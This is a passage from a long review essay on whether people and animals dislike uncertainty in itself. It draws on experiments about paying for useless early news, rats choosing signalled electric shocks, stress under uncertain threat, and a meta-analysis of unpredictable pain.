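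People seem to have had a different motive for paying in *Paying for confidence* (Eliaz and Schotter, 2010). The researchers hid $20 in one of two boxes. Box A had a 100% chance of holding the money in one state of the world and a 60% chance in the other, so it was the better choice in both. Yet 18 of 23 people paid 50 cents to learn which state it was before choosing.

Some of those who paid may have failed to notice that they would choose box A whatever the state. The researchers therefore asked another group to say beforehand which box they would choose in each state, and 11 of 21 still paid. But when people could learn the state only after choosing a box, only 1 of 21 paid, although they would have learned just as much about their chance of winning.

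Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people pay to feel confident at the moment they decide. They write the value of a choice with a probability θ of winning as

V = θ + v(θ)

where v(θ) is the pleasure of being confident, which grows faster the closer θ comes to certainty. Suppose that v(θ) = θ² and that the two states are equally likely. Without the news, someone who chooses box A has an 80% chance of winning, and V is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. With the news, their chance is 100% half the time and 60% the other half. The average chance is still 80%, but the average confidence term is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, so V is 1.48. This small gain would make the news worth buying even though it changes nothing about the money.

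Relief from a long wait can't explain these purchases, because participants received their payment immediately after choosing a box. Confidence in a decision can't explain why Bennett's participants paid, because they had no decision to feel confident about. So people evidently buy useless information for more than one reason.

### Relief or a pleasant wait

The relief account holds that people pay because each moment of uncertainty is unpleasant. In a simple form, it makes

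value of early news = k × H × T

where H is the entropy that the news removes, T is how much sooner the news arrives, and k is how unpleasant a second of uncertainty is at one bit. A lottery with even odds has the highest entropy, so demand should peak at 50%.

For each participant, Bennett and colleagues fitted a model with a penalty for prolonged uncertainty. It described 37 of the 40 participants better than a model in which people care only about money. This shows that people valued the information, but not why, because neither model included the pleasure of looking forward to a win.

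The anticipation account starts from that pleasure, but early news cannot make people more hopeful on average. Someone with an 80% chance of a prize will hear good news 80% of the time and lose all hope the other 20%, so the average is still 80%. People who enjoy hope in proportion to their chance of winning would therefore not care when the news came. People would value early news only if good news pleased them more than bad news hurt them, which Eliaz and Schotter's curve for confidence also implies.

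Iigaya and colleagues propose that surprise makes the difference. They assume that a person who expects a reward R after a wait of T seconds enjoys the wait more and more as the reward approaches. At time t, the pleasure of anticipation is

a(t) = R × e^(−ν(T − t))

where ν sets how steeply the pleasure rises towards the end. The value Q of a signal that the reward is coming is then

Q = (η₀ + c|δ|) × V[anticipation] + V[reward]

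V[anticipation] is the total pleasure over the wait, and V[reward] is the value of the reward itself, both discounted for delay. The weight η₀ is how much anticipation counts when there is no surprise. The prediction error δ is the difference between what the signal indicates and what the person expected, and c sets how much this surprise intensifies the anticipation.

These formulas explain why the pigeons preferred a signalled 50% chance of food to certain food. When the chance was 50%, the signal that food is coming is a pleasant surprise, so the bird enjoys the wait more than if food had been certain all along. The preference appears only when the wait is long enough for the extra pleasure to outweigh the lost food. The eager pecking after the good signal also fits this explanation.

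Despite their different psychology, the two accounts respond similarly to the odds of winning. Take a prize worth 1, with nothing to dread in losing, and let A be the pleasure of anticipating a certain prize. Without early news, a person with probability p of winning gets an average of pη₀A from anticipation. With early news, they learn of a win with probability p and are surprised by 1 − p, so they get p(η₀ + c(1 − p))A. The difference is

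value of early news = c × p × (1 − p) × A

and this also peaks at 50%. In the full model the surprise includes the pleasure of the coming wait, which moves the peak somewhat lower. Demand that rises and falls with uncertainty is therefore poor evidence for relief.

The two accounts differ much more clearly for losses. On the anticipation account, confirming a loss intensifies dread, so people should pay to stay ignorant. The table gives the value of early news as a percentage of its value for an even chance of a prize. These percentages apply if the gains and losses are equal in size and people dread losses as strongly as they savour gains.

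| Prospect | Relief | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a prize | 47% | 36% |
| 50% chance of a prize | 100% | 100% |
| 90% chance of a prize | 47% | 36% |
| 50% chance of a loss | 100% | −100% |
| 90% chance of a loss | 47% | −36% |

### Longer waits

Iigaya and colleagues tested their account by varying the wait for a reward. In each trial, 14 heterosexual men had an even chance of seeing an erotic picture, and chose whether to find out immediately if they would see it. The researchers used pictures because, unlike money, participants could enjoy them as soon as they received them. Participants showed no clear preference when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but chose to find out early significantly more often when it was 20 or 40 seconds. A second experiment, with 31 people and waits of random length, gave a similar result.

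The researchers argue that entropy cannot explain why demand for early news grows with the wait, because a coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit however long the wait. But if every second of uncertainty is unpleasant, early news spares people more of it when the wait is longer, so the relief account also predicts this growth. The researchers' model fitted better than standard learning models and simpler versions of itself. None of those models included a penalty for uncertainty, so the comparison did not test the relief account, just as Bennett's comparison did not include anticipation.

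Bennett and colleagues ran a second experiment whose results are harder to explain by relief. They showed participants a card every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, so the whole wait lasted 6, 18 or 30 seconds. The informative cards spared participants five times as many seconds of uncertainty at the slowest speed as at the fastest. If the relief formula were right, people should have wanted these cards most at the slowest speed, but they chose them slightly less often as the cards slowed down. People may value relief less when it comes later, as they do money, but models with this kind of discounting did not fit most participants any better. The effect of speed was small, and Bennett and colleagues call for further tests of whether it is robust.

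### Paying to stay ignorant

People will pay to avoid news they expect to be bad. In *Valuation of knowledge and ignorance in mesolimbic reward circuitry* (2018), Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot offered people early news of lotteries whose outcomes they could not change. Participants paid to find out early when they expected good news, and paid not to when they expected bad news. This is strong evidence that relief from uncertainty is not the only motive, because someone who wanted only that relief should not pay to prolong the uncertainty. ScienceDaily's *How your brain decides between knowledge and ignorance* (2019) reports the lead author's suggestion that the same wish to avoid bad news leads people to avoid medical screening even when it could save their lives.

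In brain scans of 36 participants, midbrain regions that contain many dopamine neurons responded to the opportunity to learn in a way that depended on how good the news was likely to be. The orbitofrontal cortex responded to the opportunity whether the news was likely to be good or bad. The researchers suggest that people have a general preference for knowledge, which the prospect of bad news can override.

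Brain recordings alone have not settled which account is right. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* reports scalp recordings made while people watched cards reveal the result of a lottery. It concludes that the findings fit both accounts, because the cards that gave the most information about the result should also have intensified savouring or dread the most.

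Experiments outside the lottery format also find that people want good news more than bad. *The demand for and avoidance of information* reports five experiments with 2,361 people. Participants were more inclined to acquire information when they expected it to be favourable. They were also more inclined to do so when the question seemed important and when it had only recently come up, even if the answer had no practical use. The effect of recency points to curiosity about a particular question, because a general dislike of uncertainty should not depend on how recently the question arose. The researchers also suggest that people savour good news and ignore bad news. If they can do that, early news becomes more attractive the likelier it is to be good, and demand need not peak when the chance of good news is 50%.

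Early news can also differ in whether it is more likely to confirm a win or a loss. Suppose a lottery has even odds. With one signal, you have a one-in-four chance of learning that you have won, and otherwise your chance of having won falls to one third. With another, you have a one-in-four chance of learning that you have lost, and otherwise your chance of having won rises to two thirds. Both remove 0.31 bits of uncertainty on average, so the relief account gives no reason to prefer either. In a large experiment published in 2023, the economists Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond found that people tended to prefer signals like the first, which can confirm a win but leave some hope otherwise. People also generally preferred more early information to less. These preferences suggest that people mostly want to know early but also care about the content of the news.

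Eliaz and Schotter found something closer to the opposite when people still had a choice to make. They added a third state, with a chance of winning midway between those in the other two, and let people ask about only one state. Most of those who paid asked whether the worst state applied, perhaps because ruling it out would make them more comfortable with their choice.

Dread doesn't always make people avoid bad news, either. Bennett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred to get news about an unavoidable electric shock early rather than late. *When knowledge hurts* reports that people will accept pain in exchange for information they cannot use to change the outcome. On the anticipation account, a person who learns that a shock is certain should suffer more during the wait. People who want this news anyway must have another motive, and relief from uncertainty is an obvious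 candidate.

### How much of the price is relief

Even if people's demand for early news depends only on how uncertain they are, they might not dislike uncertainty. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model works equally well with a reward for gaining information in place of a penalty for being uncertain. A penalty of k for each remaining bit of uncertainty and a bonus of k for each bit removed rank the options identically, as long as every option starts with the same uncertainty. People might therefore buy early news because they enjoy finding out, much as they buy crosswords because they enjoy solving them.

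The two motives would lead to different choices if people could avoid the uncertainty altogether. Someone who dislikes uncertainty would choose a certain reward over an equally valuable lottery with early news, while someone who enjoys finding out would choose the lottery. The pigeons that preferred a signalled 50% chance of food to certain food behaved more like someone who enjoys finding out, although the pleasure of anticipation could also explain their choice. In the experiments by Bennett and colleagues and by Iigaya and colleagues, every option was a lottery, so people could not choose a certain reward instead.

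*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (2024) gives the best indication of how much people pay to remove uncertainty, because it also measured what they paid for information about rewards that were already certain. People paid an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain rewards and 0.72 cents for information about certain ones. The monkeys in the study also paid more when the reward was uncertain. Since people paid 0.72 cents even when there was no uncertainty to relieve, uncertainty accounted for only the other 0.34 cents, or about a third of what they paid. Some people may have bought information about certain rewards out of habit or because they had not noticed that the reward was certain, and others may have liked having the result confirmed.

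A third is probably a high estimate of relief's share in that experiment, because the extra 0.34 cents could also reflect the pleasure of a surprise or of finding out. The share is likely to differ elsewhere, and may be close to zero in pigeons, which sometimes choose uncertainty over guaranteed food. It could be larger for people awaiting a shock, because they have nothing pleasant to look forward to.

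## Rats that accept worse shocks in exchange for a warning

Rats seem to want to know when an electric shock is coming, even when they cannot prevent it. In 1963 Lockard put rats in a box with two compartments and gave them the same shocks on either side. On one side, a flashing light came on five seconds before each shock, and the rats were on that side for about 90% of the shocks. Other rats, for which the light flashed at random, showed no preference.

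### What a lever press bought

In 1973, Badia, Culbertson and Harsh tested how much worse a shock rats would accept in exchange for a warning. The shocks came without warning until the rat pressed a lever, which turned on a signal before every shock for a set time. The rat then had to press again to get the warnings back. *Preference for signaled shock* (Arabian and Desiderato, 1975) describes a similar experiment in which each press gave the rat three minutes of warnings. A light stayed on throughout, and a short tone came before each shock. Pressing the lever could not prevent, delay or shorten any shock.

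Badia's team then made the signalled shocks longer or stronger and left the unsignalled ones unchanged. Terhoch's (2021) review of this research, *Revisão Sistemática sobre Preferência por Choques Sinalizados*, reports that rats still chose the signalled shocks when these lasted two to nine times as long or were two to three times as strong. In another experiment from 1973, by Badia, Coker and Harsh, rats chose signalled shocks that came four to eight times as often. When neither kind came with a warning, the rats chose the less frequent shocks, which shows that they could tell the difference.

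The rats accepted extra pain in exchange for the warnings, since they could have had the milder shocks by leaving the lever alone. A rat that accepted shocks nine times as long spent nine times as long being shocked in total. But the extra shock is only a rough measure of how much the rats valued the warnings. Doubling a current need not double the pain, and the rats got the warnings straight away but felt the extra pain later, so it may have counted for less in their choice.

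Badia, Harsh and Abbott reviewed 36 animal studies in 1979 and concluded that rats prefer signalled shocks to unsignalled ones, whether or not they can avoid or escape them, and that fish and birds do too. The three reviewers disagreed with other researchers about why animals have this preference.

### Bracing for the shock

Rats may prefer shocks that come with a warning because it lets them brace themselves, by moving or perhaps by releasing natural painkillers, and so feel less pain. Psychologists call this the preparatory-response hypothesis. It can explain the preference without assuming that rats dislike uncertainty itself.

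If the bars of the floor keep the same electrical polarity, a rat can reduce the shock by moving to a spot where it receives little current. Kruger, Campbell and Crabtree found in 1981 that their rats preferred signalled shocks when the polarity was fixed, but lost the preference when it alternated. But Terhoch lists ten other studies that used alternating polarity, and eight of them still found the preference. So did three studies that delivered the shock directly to the tail, where moving does not help.

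The evidence conflicts on whether warnings help by triggering the body's own painkillers. In 1979 Fanselow gave rats naloxone, a drug that blocks the body's opioids, and they showed no preference for signalled shocks, which is consistent with this explanation. But when Hymowitz and Natelson gave up to four times that dose to rats that already had the preference, the preference remained. Untrained rats given Fanselow's dose before one early session still developed it.

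Signalled shocks may even feel worse to a rat than unsignalled ones. Ralph Miller and colleagues (1983) trained rats to press one lever after a strong shock and another after a weak one, then gave them shocks of intermediate strength. The rats pressed the "strong" lever more often when a signal had come first. If bracing made signalled shocks hurt less, they should have pressed it less often. Badia, Harsh and Abbott also pointed out that it is hard to believe bracing could make up for a shock nine times as long.

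### Knowing when it is safe

If a tone precedes every shock, its absence means that no shock is coming, so the rat can relax until the tone sounds. Without warnings, a shock could come at any time. According to Martin Seligman's safety-signal hypothesis, a signalled shock hurts just as much as an unsignalled one, but the rat spends less time afraid.

Seligman tested this in 1968 with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Frightened rats stop pressing. Rats that received signalled shocks eventually pressed at about 65% of their usual rate, and those that received unsignalled shocks at about 5%. In *Safety signal hypothesis*, Seligman and Binik regard measurements of when and how much animals are afraid as the most direct evidence for the hypothesis.

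Hymowitz and Natelson made the signals unreliable in two ways, to separate the effect of signalling danger from the effect of signalling safety. When a signal came before every shock and at no other time, five of six rats preferred the signalled side. When half the signals were false alarms, but the absence of a signal still meant safety, three of six preferred it. When half the shocks came without a signal, so the rats were never safe, only one of six did. The groups are small, but the results suggest that knowing when they are safe matters more to rats than knowing exactly when they are in danger.

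A hospital case supports the same conclusion. Derrickson, Neef and Cataldo (1993) worked with a nine-month-old baby who had spent his whole life in hospital and regularly needed painful procedures. They introduced lights and sounds that came on only before these procedures. The baby then smiled more and cried less, including during harmless care such as baths, when the lights and sounds were off.

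For this explanation to work, a small chance of shock must frighten an animal more than in proportion to its size. Suppose a shock comes once every 100 seconds. Without a warning, each second carries a 1% chance of shock. With a perfect one-second warning, 99 seconds are safe and one carries a 100% chance. If fear were proportional to the chance of a shock, both arrangements would produce the same total:

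100 × 0.01 = 1 × 1 = 1

If fear instead grows with the square root of the chance of a shock, the total fear is 100 × √0.01 = 10 without a warning and 1 with one. The rat would then have good reason to accept worse shocks in exchange for the warning, even though it fears only the pain.

### Safe periods without warnings

Arabian and Desiderato tried to separate the effect of safety from the effect of warnings by giving rats safe periods without warnings. They confined 24 rats to each side of a two-sided box for 20 minutes a day. In some conditions, shocks came only during a ten-minute period when a light was on, so darkness meant safety. In some conditions, a five-second tone also came before each shock. They then let the rats move freely, without shocks or tones, and recorded where the rats spent their time.

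| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Safe periods and warnings, or neither | 72% of time on the side with both |
| Safe periods without warnings, or neither | 82% of time on the side with safe periods |
| Safe periods on both sides, warnings on one | 82% of time on the side without warnings |

The researchers concluded that rats want safety and dislike warnings, because a tone that comes before every shock becomes frightening. Bracing for a shock can't explain why rats would avoid a warning.

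But the last row of the table is also hard to explain with the safety-signal hypothesis. On the side where a tone preceded every shock, the rats were in danger for only five five-second periods, or 25 seconds out of the 20 minutes. On the other side, they were in danger for the whole ten minutes that the light was on. If rats simply wanted to spend less time in danger, they should have preferred the tones. Arabian and Desiderato suggest that the sharp fear caused by the tones outweighed the extra safety, but then rats should often avoid warnings, and in most experiments they choose them.

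Another difficulty comes from Abbott and Badia, who found in 1979 that rats' preference for signalled shocks increased with the length of the signal, even though a longer signal leaves less safe time.

### Fear of the box

In 1980 Fanselow reported an experiment that contradicts all the explanations given so far. Rats could choose between a side without signals and a side where a signal marked times when no shock would come, and they chose the side without signals. The preparatory-response hypothesis predicts no preference, since shocks came without warning on both sides, and the safety-signal hypothesis predicts that rats will choose the side with the signal.

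Fanselow's explanation is that rats avoid whichever place frightens them more. He relied on a theory of learning that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, in which all the cues present at a shock compete to become frightening. After each moment, the fear V attached to a cue changes by

ΔV = k × (λ − total V of all cues present)

where k is the speed of learning and λ is 100 if a shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a shock comes in one moment out of ten. Without any signal, the fear attached to the box settles at 10, where its gains balance its losses. If a tone comes before every shock, the tone ends up with all 100 units of fear and the box with none. If a safety signal is on half the time, all the shocks fall in the other half, so the box without the signal brings a shock in one moment out of five, and its fear settles at 20.

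A rat that prefers the less frightening box will therefore choose the tone over no signal, and no signal over the safety signal, as Fanselow's rats did. Average fear over the whole session is 10 in all three cases, so the explanation works only if the rat chooses mainly when no signal is on.

Fanselow also left some rats in the unsignalled box without shocks, so that their fear of it would fade. These rats later spent 60% of their time on the signalled side, compared with 84% for rats that he had left in an unfamiliar box. His theory predicted this difference, but other theories can also explain it if the rats had learned that shocks were less likely in the unsignalled box.

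Safety signals can be attractive in other settings. In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, rats could avoid shocks by pressing either of two levers, and they pressed more often on the lever that also produced a safety signal. In that experiment, though, the signal followed the rat's own successful action.

### Information for its own sake

Rats may instead value the warning's information for its own sake. Only this explanation requires an intrinsic dislike of uncertainty, or at least an intrinsic liking for information. Bracing, safety and fear of the box all explain the preference by fear of pain or attempts to reduce it.

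Seligman and Binik note that this explanation makes almost the same predictions as the safety-signal hypothesis. When a shock comes once in 100 seconds, each second carries a 1% chance of shock, which has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Without a warning, the uncertainty adds up to about 8 bits over the 100 seconds, and a perfect warning removes all of it. A rat that dislikes uncertainty and a rat that is disproportionately afraid of small chances will therefore both accept worse shocks in exchange for a warning.

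In 1977, Safarjan and D'Amato found some support for the idea that rats value information. Their rats preferred warnings of a fixed length to warnings of varying length. Both kinds marked the safe periods equally well, but the rats could predict exactly when the shock would come only with the fixed ones. They could also have used this knowledge to time their bracing, though. By contrast, Arabian and Desiderato's rats avoided tones that signaled when the shocks would come, and Fanselow's rats avoided a signal that marked when they were safe.

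Experiments on people have not settled the matter either. In 1967 Badia, Suter and Lewis found that 22 of 40 people chose signalled shocks when every trial brought a shock, and 27 of 40 when only a quarter of trials did. They attributed the increase to information, because in the second case the signal also revealed whether a shock would come at all. But a difference of five people could easily be due to chance.

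Terhoch counted the later experiments for and against each explanation. There were two for and six against bracing, two for and two against safety, and two for and one against information. Fear of the box had two for and none against, but both were Fanselow's own. The rats' willingness to accept much worse shocks therefore strongly suggests that they want warnings, but it is only weak evidence that they dislike uncertainty.

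### Dread of a certain shock

Some people will also accept a stronger shock to avoid waiting for a weaker one, even when both are certain. Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread*, scanned people's brains while they waited for electric shocks whose strength and timing they knew in advance, and also offered them choices between shocks. In those who preferred a stronger shock soon to a weaker one later, activity in brain regions that respond to pain rose faster during the wait, even when they had no choice to make. Berns and colleagues suggest that dread comes partly from attention to the expected pain.

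Uncertainty cannot explain this choice, because the entropy was zero, but dread can. Suppose each second of waiting makes a shock worse by 2% of its strength. A shock of strength 60 after 30 seconds is then as bad as an immediate shock of 60 × 1.6 = 96, so a person would prefer an immediate shock of 80.

To find out what uncertainty adds to an unpleasant wait, we must therefore subtract the dread that would be there anyway. In the example, waiting 30 seconds for a shock of strength 60 that is sure to come adds 36 units. If dread is proportional to the chance of the shock, waiting for a 50% chance of it should add 18. If it adds 25 instead, uncertainty accounts for at most the remaining 7, and perhaps for none of them if small chances cause more dread than their size warrants. The evidence would be much clearer if people found the wait for a possible shock worse than the wait for a certain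 one.

The rats may have accepted stronger shocks to spend less time in dread, as some of the people in the scanner did. Without a warning, a rat may dread the next shock for minutes, but a reliable signal limits the dread to a few seconds.

### People who would rather not be warned

If attention makes dread worse, a warning can do harm by making it harder to think about something else. The psychologist Suzanne Miller distinguishes monitors, who look for information about a threat, from blunters, who prefer to distract themselves. In an experiment she published in 1987, people facing a possible electric shock could listen for information about it or to music. Those her questionnaire identified as monitors tended to choose the information, while those it identified as blunters tended to choose the music.

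Like the people who paid to avoid bad news about a lottery, the blunters accepted more uncertainty than they had to. They may still have disliked the uncertainty, but less than they disliked thinking about the shock.

A mixture of monitors and blunters might also explain why Furedy's laboratory in Toronto repeatedly found no overall preference for signalled shocks in people, since the two groups' preferences would cancel out. Rats choose warnings more consistently than people do, perhaps partly because they have little to distract them in a bare chamber.

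## Whether uncertain shocks are more stressful and more painful

Uncertainty could make the wait for an electric shock more stressful, or it could make the shock itself hurt more. People can rate their stress during the wait and their pain afterwards, so experimenters can study the two effects separately. Uncertainty seems to increase stress, but on average it hardly changes pain.

### Stress in a guessing game

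In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), 45 healthy adults played a guessing game with 320 rounds. In each round, they saw one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. Whenever a snake appeared, they got a painful shock to the left hand. A correct guess earned five pence but did not prevent the shock.

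The two rocks' chances of hiding a snake added up to 100%, so if rock A hid one 90% of the time, rock B hid one 10% of the time. Every 26 to 38 rounds the odds changed without notice, to 90/10, 70/30 or 50/50, so participants had to keep learning them. They rated their stress 65 times during the task. The researchers also recorded pupil size in 22 participants, and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, in 37.

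To estimate how uncertain each person was at any moment, the researchers fitted a learning model to that person's guesses. The model starts each round with an estimate of the odds and corrects it after the outcome, correcting it more when the person is unsure of the odds or thinks they are changing. This model explained the guesses much better than two simpler ones.

Even someone who knows the odds exactly cannot tell what the next rock hides. De Berker and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty irreducible. If a person believes that the chance of a snake is p, then

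irreducible uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Like entropy, this is highest at a 50% chance, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and to 0.09 at 10% or 90%.

People reported the most stress when their irreducible uncertainty was high. Irreducible uncertainty predicted their stress ratings better than the surprise of recent outcomes, their uncertainty about the odds, or their uncertainty about how fast the odds were changing. Recent shocks also raised stress. Irreducible uncertainty, recent shocks and the previous stress rating together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in stress.

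At the start of a round, pupil size and skin conductance were also highest when people thought the chance of a shock was about 50%, and lower when they were fairly sure either way. People whose stress ratings depended more on uncertainty tended to show larger physical responses to it.

### What the extra stress may come from

Stress followed uncertainty and not simply the likelihood of a shock. If both rocks appeared equally often, participants got a shock in half the rounds whether the odds were 90/10 or 50/50, so the number of shocks cannot easily explain these results.

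Disproportionate fear of small chances could explain the results, however, as it could explain why rats want warnings. Suppose fear grows with the square root of the chance of a shock. The average fear per round is then

Odds of 90/10: (√0.9 + √0.1) / 2 ≈ 0.63

Odds of 50/50: √0.5 ≈ 0.71

Someone who fears only the shocks would be more afraid at a 50% chance of shock than, on average, at 10% and 90%, because going from 50% to 10% lowers fear by about 0.39, while going from 50% to 90% raises it by only about 0.24. De Berker and colleagues compared uncertainty with surprise, but not with a model in which people fear only the shocks.

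Uncertainty also reduced how much participants could earn. Someone who had learned the odds could earn an average of 4.5 pence per round at 90/10 but only 2.5 pence at 50/50. Participants might have found the even odds stressful partly because they kept guessing wrong. A version of the experiment without guesses or payments would remove this practical disadvantage of uncertainty.

Signs of stress also don't always indicate dislike. Pupils widen with uncertainty even in games that offer only rewards, so wide pupils may show alertness instead of distress. In the guessing game, people whose stress ratings depended more on uncertainty tended to guess correctly more often. The researchers suggest that stress helps people learn under threat. But participants rated how stressed they felt, and at least some of that stress was probably unpleasant.

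Other experiments suggest that uncertain threats cause more anxiety than the expected pain alone would justify. *Neuroimaging-based evidence for sympathetic correlation between brain activity and peripheral vasomotion* reports that people were about as anxious when they did not know how strong a painful stimulus would be as when they knew it would be strong, even though they had less pain to expect on average in the uncertain case. Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017), in *Dread of uncertain pain*, reported high anxiety after cues that were followed by a shock only half the time. Disproportionate fear of small chances could again explain both findings.

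The guessing game cannot show whether waiting for a possible shock is more stressful than waiting for a certain one, because neither rock ever guaranteed a shock. Participants also rated their stress only every four to six rounds, so each rating covers several rounds rather than the wait after a particular rock.

### Sixty-seven studies of pain ratings

Uncertainty has much less effect on pain. *The effect of unpredictability on the perception of pain* (2024), a meta-analysis by Pavy, Zaman and colleagues, statistically combined the results of 67 studies, which included 73 separate groups and 2,047 healthy volunteers in all. Each study compared people's ratings of equally strong stimuli, such as shocks or heat, with more or less information about when the stimulus would come, how strong it would be, how long it would last or where on the body it would occur.

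The studies yielded 188 comparisons. Pavy and colleagues expressed each one as an effect size called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average rating when predictable − average rating when unpredictable) / standard deviation

with a small correction for the size of the group. A negative g means that unpredictable stimuli hurt more. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, for example, a g of −0.2 means that people rate unpredictable stimuli 3 points higher.

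Some studies did not report everything needed for the calculation. The researchers therefore ran the analysis twice, first with only the complete data and then with statistical estimates in place of the missing values. The p-value in the table is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if unpredictability has no effect.

| Rating | Data | Comparisons | Pooled g | p |
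|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Complete only | 104 | −0.027 | 0.741 |
| Intensity | With estimated values | 171 | −0.043 | 0.415 |
| Unpleasantness | Complete only | 9 | 0.263 | 0.578 |
| Unpleasantness | With estimated values | 17 | 0.094 | 0.729 |

None of these averages differs reliably from zero. For intensity, the larger analysis gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.06, so unpredictability probably raises intensity ratings by no more than 0.15 standard deviations on average. The better-designed studies alone gave similar results. For unpleasantness, the interval is about −0.47 to 0.66, so the average effect could be sizeable in either direction.

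What people were uncertain about also made little difference. Knowing when a stimulus would come did not make it hurt less. This counts against the idea that people feel less pain from a signalled shock because they brace for it, but is consistent with Seligman's safety-signal hypothesis, in which warnings reduce fear but not pain.

Unpredictability may still matter even though its average effect is near zero. Pavy and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.63 and 0.55. Before they filled in the missing values, 68 comparisons showed noticeably more pain when the stimulus was unpredictable and 50 showed noticeably less. The results vary more between studies than chance alone can explain, so something else must determine the direction of the effect.

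### Expectation and fear

Experiments that make pain unpredictable often also change how much pain people expect. People who see a cue for mild heat expect mild heat, but if the cue could mean mild or strong heat, they expect something in between. In the meta-analysis, people tended to rate pain higher in whichever condition led them to expect more of it.

Pavy and colleagues therefore separately analyzed comparisons where the expected pain was equal. Unpredictable stimuli then seemed slightly more painful, with a g of −0.100 in the complete data (p = 0.175) and −0.118 with estimated values (p = 0.061). Neither result is statistically significant, but a small effect remains possible. If the standard deviation is 15 points on a 100-point scale, a g of −0.118 is a difference of less than 2 points.

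These two figures are the most relevant to intrinsic aversion because they come closest to separating uncertainty from the amount of pain people expect. But the researchers calculated expected pain from the stimuli participants received, not from participants' own predictions. If uncertain participants expected more pain than the average, that pessimism could explain even this small difference.

Fear may also help explain the differences in pain. In groups with complete data, the condition that caused more fear or anxiety also produced higher pain ratings, whether it was predictable or unpredictable. A difference of 10 points on a 100-point anxiety scale went with about 0.2 standard deviations more pain. However, there were only 12 such groups, and the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers filled in missing data with estimates.

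If fear does increase pain, uncertainty could worsen pain indirectly, mainly in people who find uncertainty frightening. In a 2017 experiment with 20 people, included in the meta-analysis, Bélanger and colleagues found that unpredictable timing led to more pain in those highly intolerant of uncertainty. Across the studies, however, Pavy and colleagues found no clear effect of how anxious people generally were, perhaps because too few had measured it.

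### Why weak stimuli hurt more and strong ones less

The meta-analysis also found that unpredictability tended to make weak stimuli more painful and strong stimuli less painful. Pavy, Zaman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations underlie the effects of unpredictable pain*, found the same pattern when they gave 41 volunteers pulses of laser heat. A simple dislike of uncertainty cannot explain this pattern, because such a dislike should make strong stimuli worse too.

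A better explanation is that people partly judge a stimulus by what they expected. Suppose heat can have a strength of 30, 50 or 70, each equally likely, and the felt pain is a weighted average of the expectation and the sensation. Someone who does not know which strength is coming expects 50. If expectation has a weight of 0.25 and sensation a weight of 0.75, then

Weak heat: 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 30 = 35

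Strong heat: 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 70 = 65

With a correct warning, the person expects exactly what comes, so the weak heat feels like 30 and the strong heat like 70. Unpredictability therefore adds 5 points to the pain of the weak heat and takes 5 off the pain of the strong heat. Heat of 50 feels the same either way, so the average over all three strengths does not change. An experimenter who tested only weak heat would conclude that uncertainty increases pain, and one who tested only strong heat would conclude that it reduces pain.

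The weights depend on how reliable each source is. In the Bayesian model of pain, which applies a standard rule for combining uncertain evidence, the general formula is

felt pain = (πₑ × E + πₛ × S) / (πₑ + πₛ)

E is the expected pain and S is the pain that the sensation alone indicates. Each one's precision, πₑ or πₛ, is 1 divided by its variance, so a narrower range of likely values means a higher precision. If the expectation has a variance of 300 and the sensation a variance of 100, the precisions are 1/300 and 1/100, and the sensation gets three quarters of the weight, as in the example.

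In this formula, uncertainty affects pain only by reducing the influence of expectation. If the person had been confident of getting 50, with a variance of only 100, expectation and sensation would have equal weight, and heat of 70 would feel like 60 instead of 65. To represent a dislike of uncertainty, the formula would need an extra term that added points to the pain of both weak and strong stimuli. The comparisons with equal expected pain suggest that any such term is small.

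### Testing the averaging model

Habermann and Büchel (2025), in *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations*, fitted a model of this kind to ratings from 59 people. Each person received heat on the forearm that the researchers had adjusted to that person's own pain ratings, with target strengths of 30, 50 and 70. The average ratings for the weakest and strongest heat were:

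| Heat | Strength known in advance | Strength unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (target 30) | 12.2 | 18.5 |
| Strong (target 70) | 67.2 | 65.6 |

The crossover appeared, but it was uneven. Not knowing the strength raised ratings of the weak heat by 6.3 points and lowered ratings of the strong heat by only 1.6. Averaging can explain this difference without a penalty for uncertainty. Even with a warning, people rated the weak heat far below its target, so an expectation of 50 is 38 points above the usual rating of the weak heat but only 17 points below that of the strong heat. It should therefore shift the weak ratings more.

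When people did not know the strength, the model's average weight on sensation was 0.74, close to the 0.75 in the example. Ratings spread out slightly further when people chose the strength themselves. The effect was weaker in an earlier group of 54 people, where uncertainty raised ratings of weak heat by about 3 points and hardly changed ratings of strong heat.

Habermann and Büchel point out that a similar bias appears when people judge sights and sounds. It can also affect judgements of other people's pain. For *Predictability modulates the anticipation and perception of pain* (2019), Peng, Huang and colleagues gave 43 volunteers weak and strong shocks. When the cue didn't indicate how strong the shock would be, participants rated the two kinds of shock as more alike than when it did. The same happened when they rated shocks they believed another person was getting, although they felt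 nothing themselves. The crossover may therefore reflect how people make judgements with incomplete information rather than any feeling about uncertainty.

The role of precision is less clear. *How the magnitude and precision of pain predictions shape pain experiences* (Derksen, Konttinen and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, 30 people received shocks of constant strength after predictions that varied in both level and precision. Their ratings moved towards the predictions. Under the averaging model, precise predictions should have moved the ratings further, but they did not. In the laser experiment, Pavy and colleagues found that less precise expectations went with lower pain ratings, the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty made pain worse.

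A vague prediction can also reduce disappointment. Derksen and colleagues found that people were disappointed when a shock hurt more than predicted, and more so if the prediction had been precise. Someone told to expect mild pain has more reason to feel let down by strong pain than someone told it could be mild or strong.

### Single studies that found more pain

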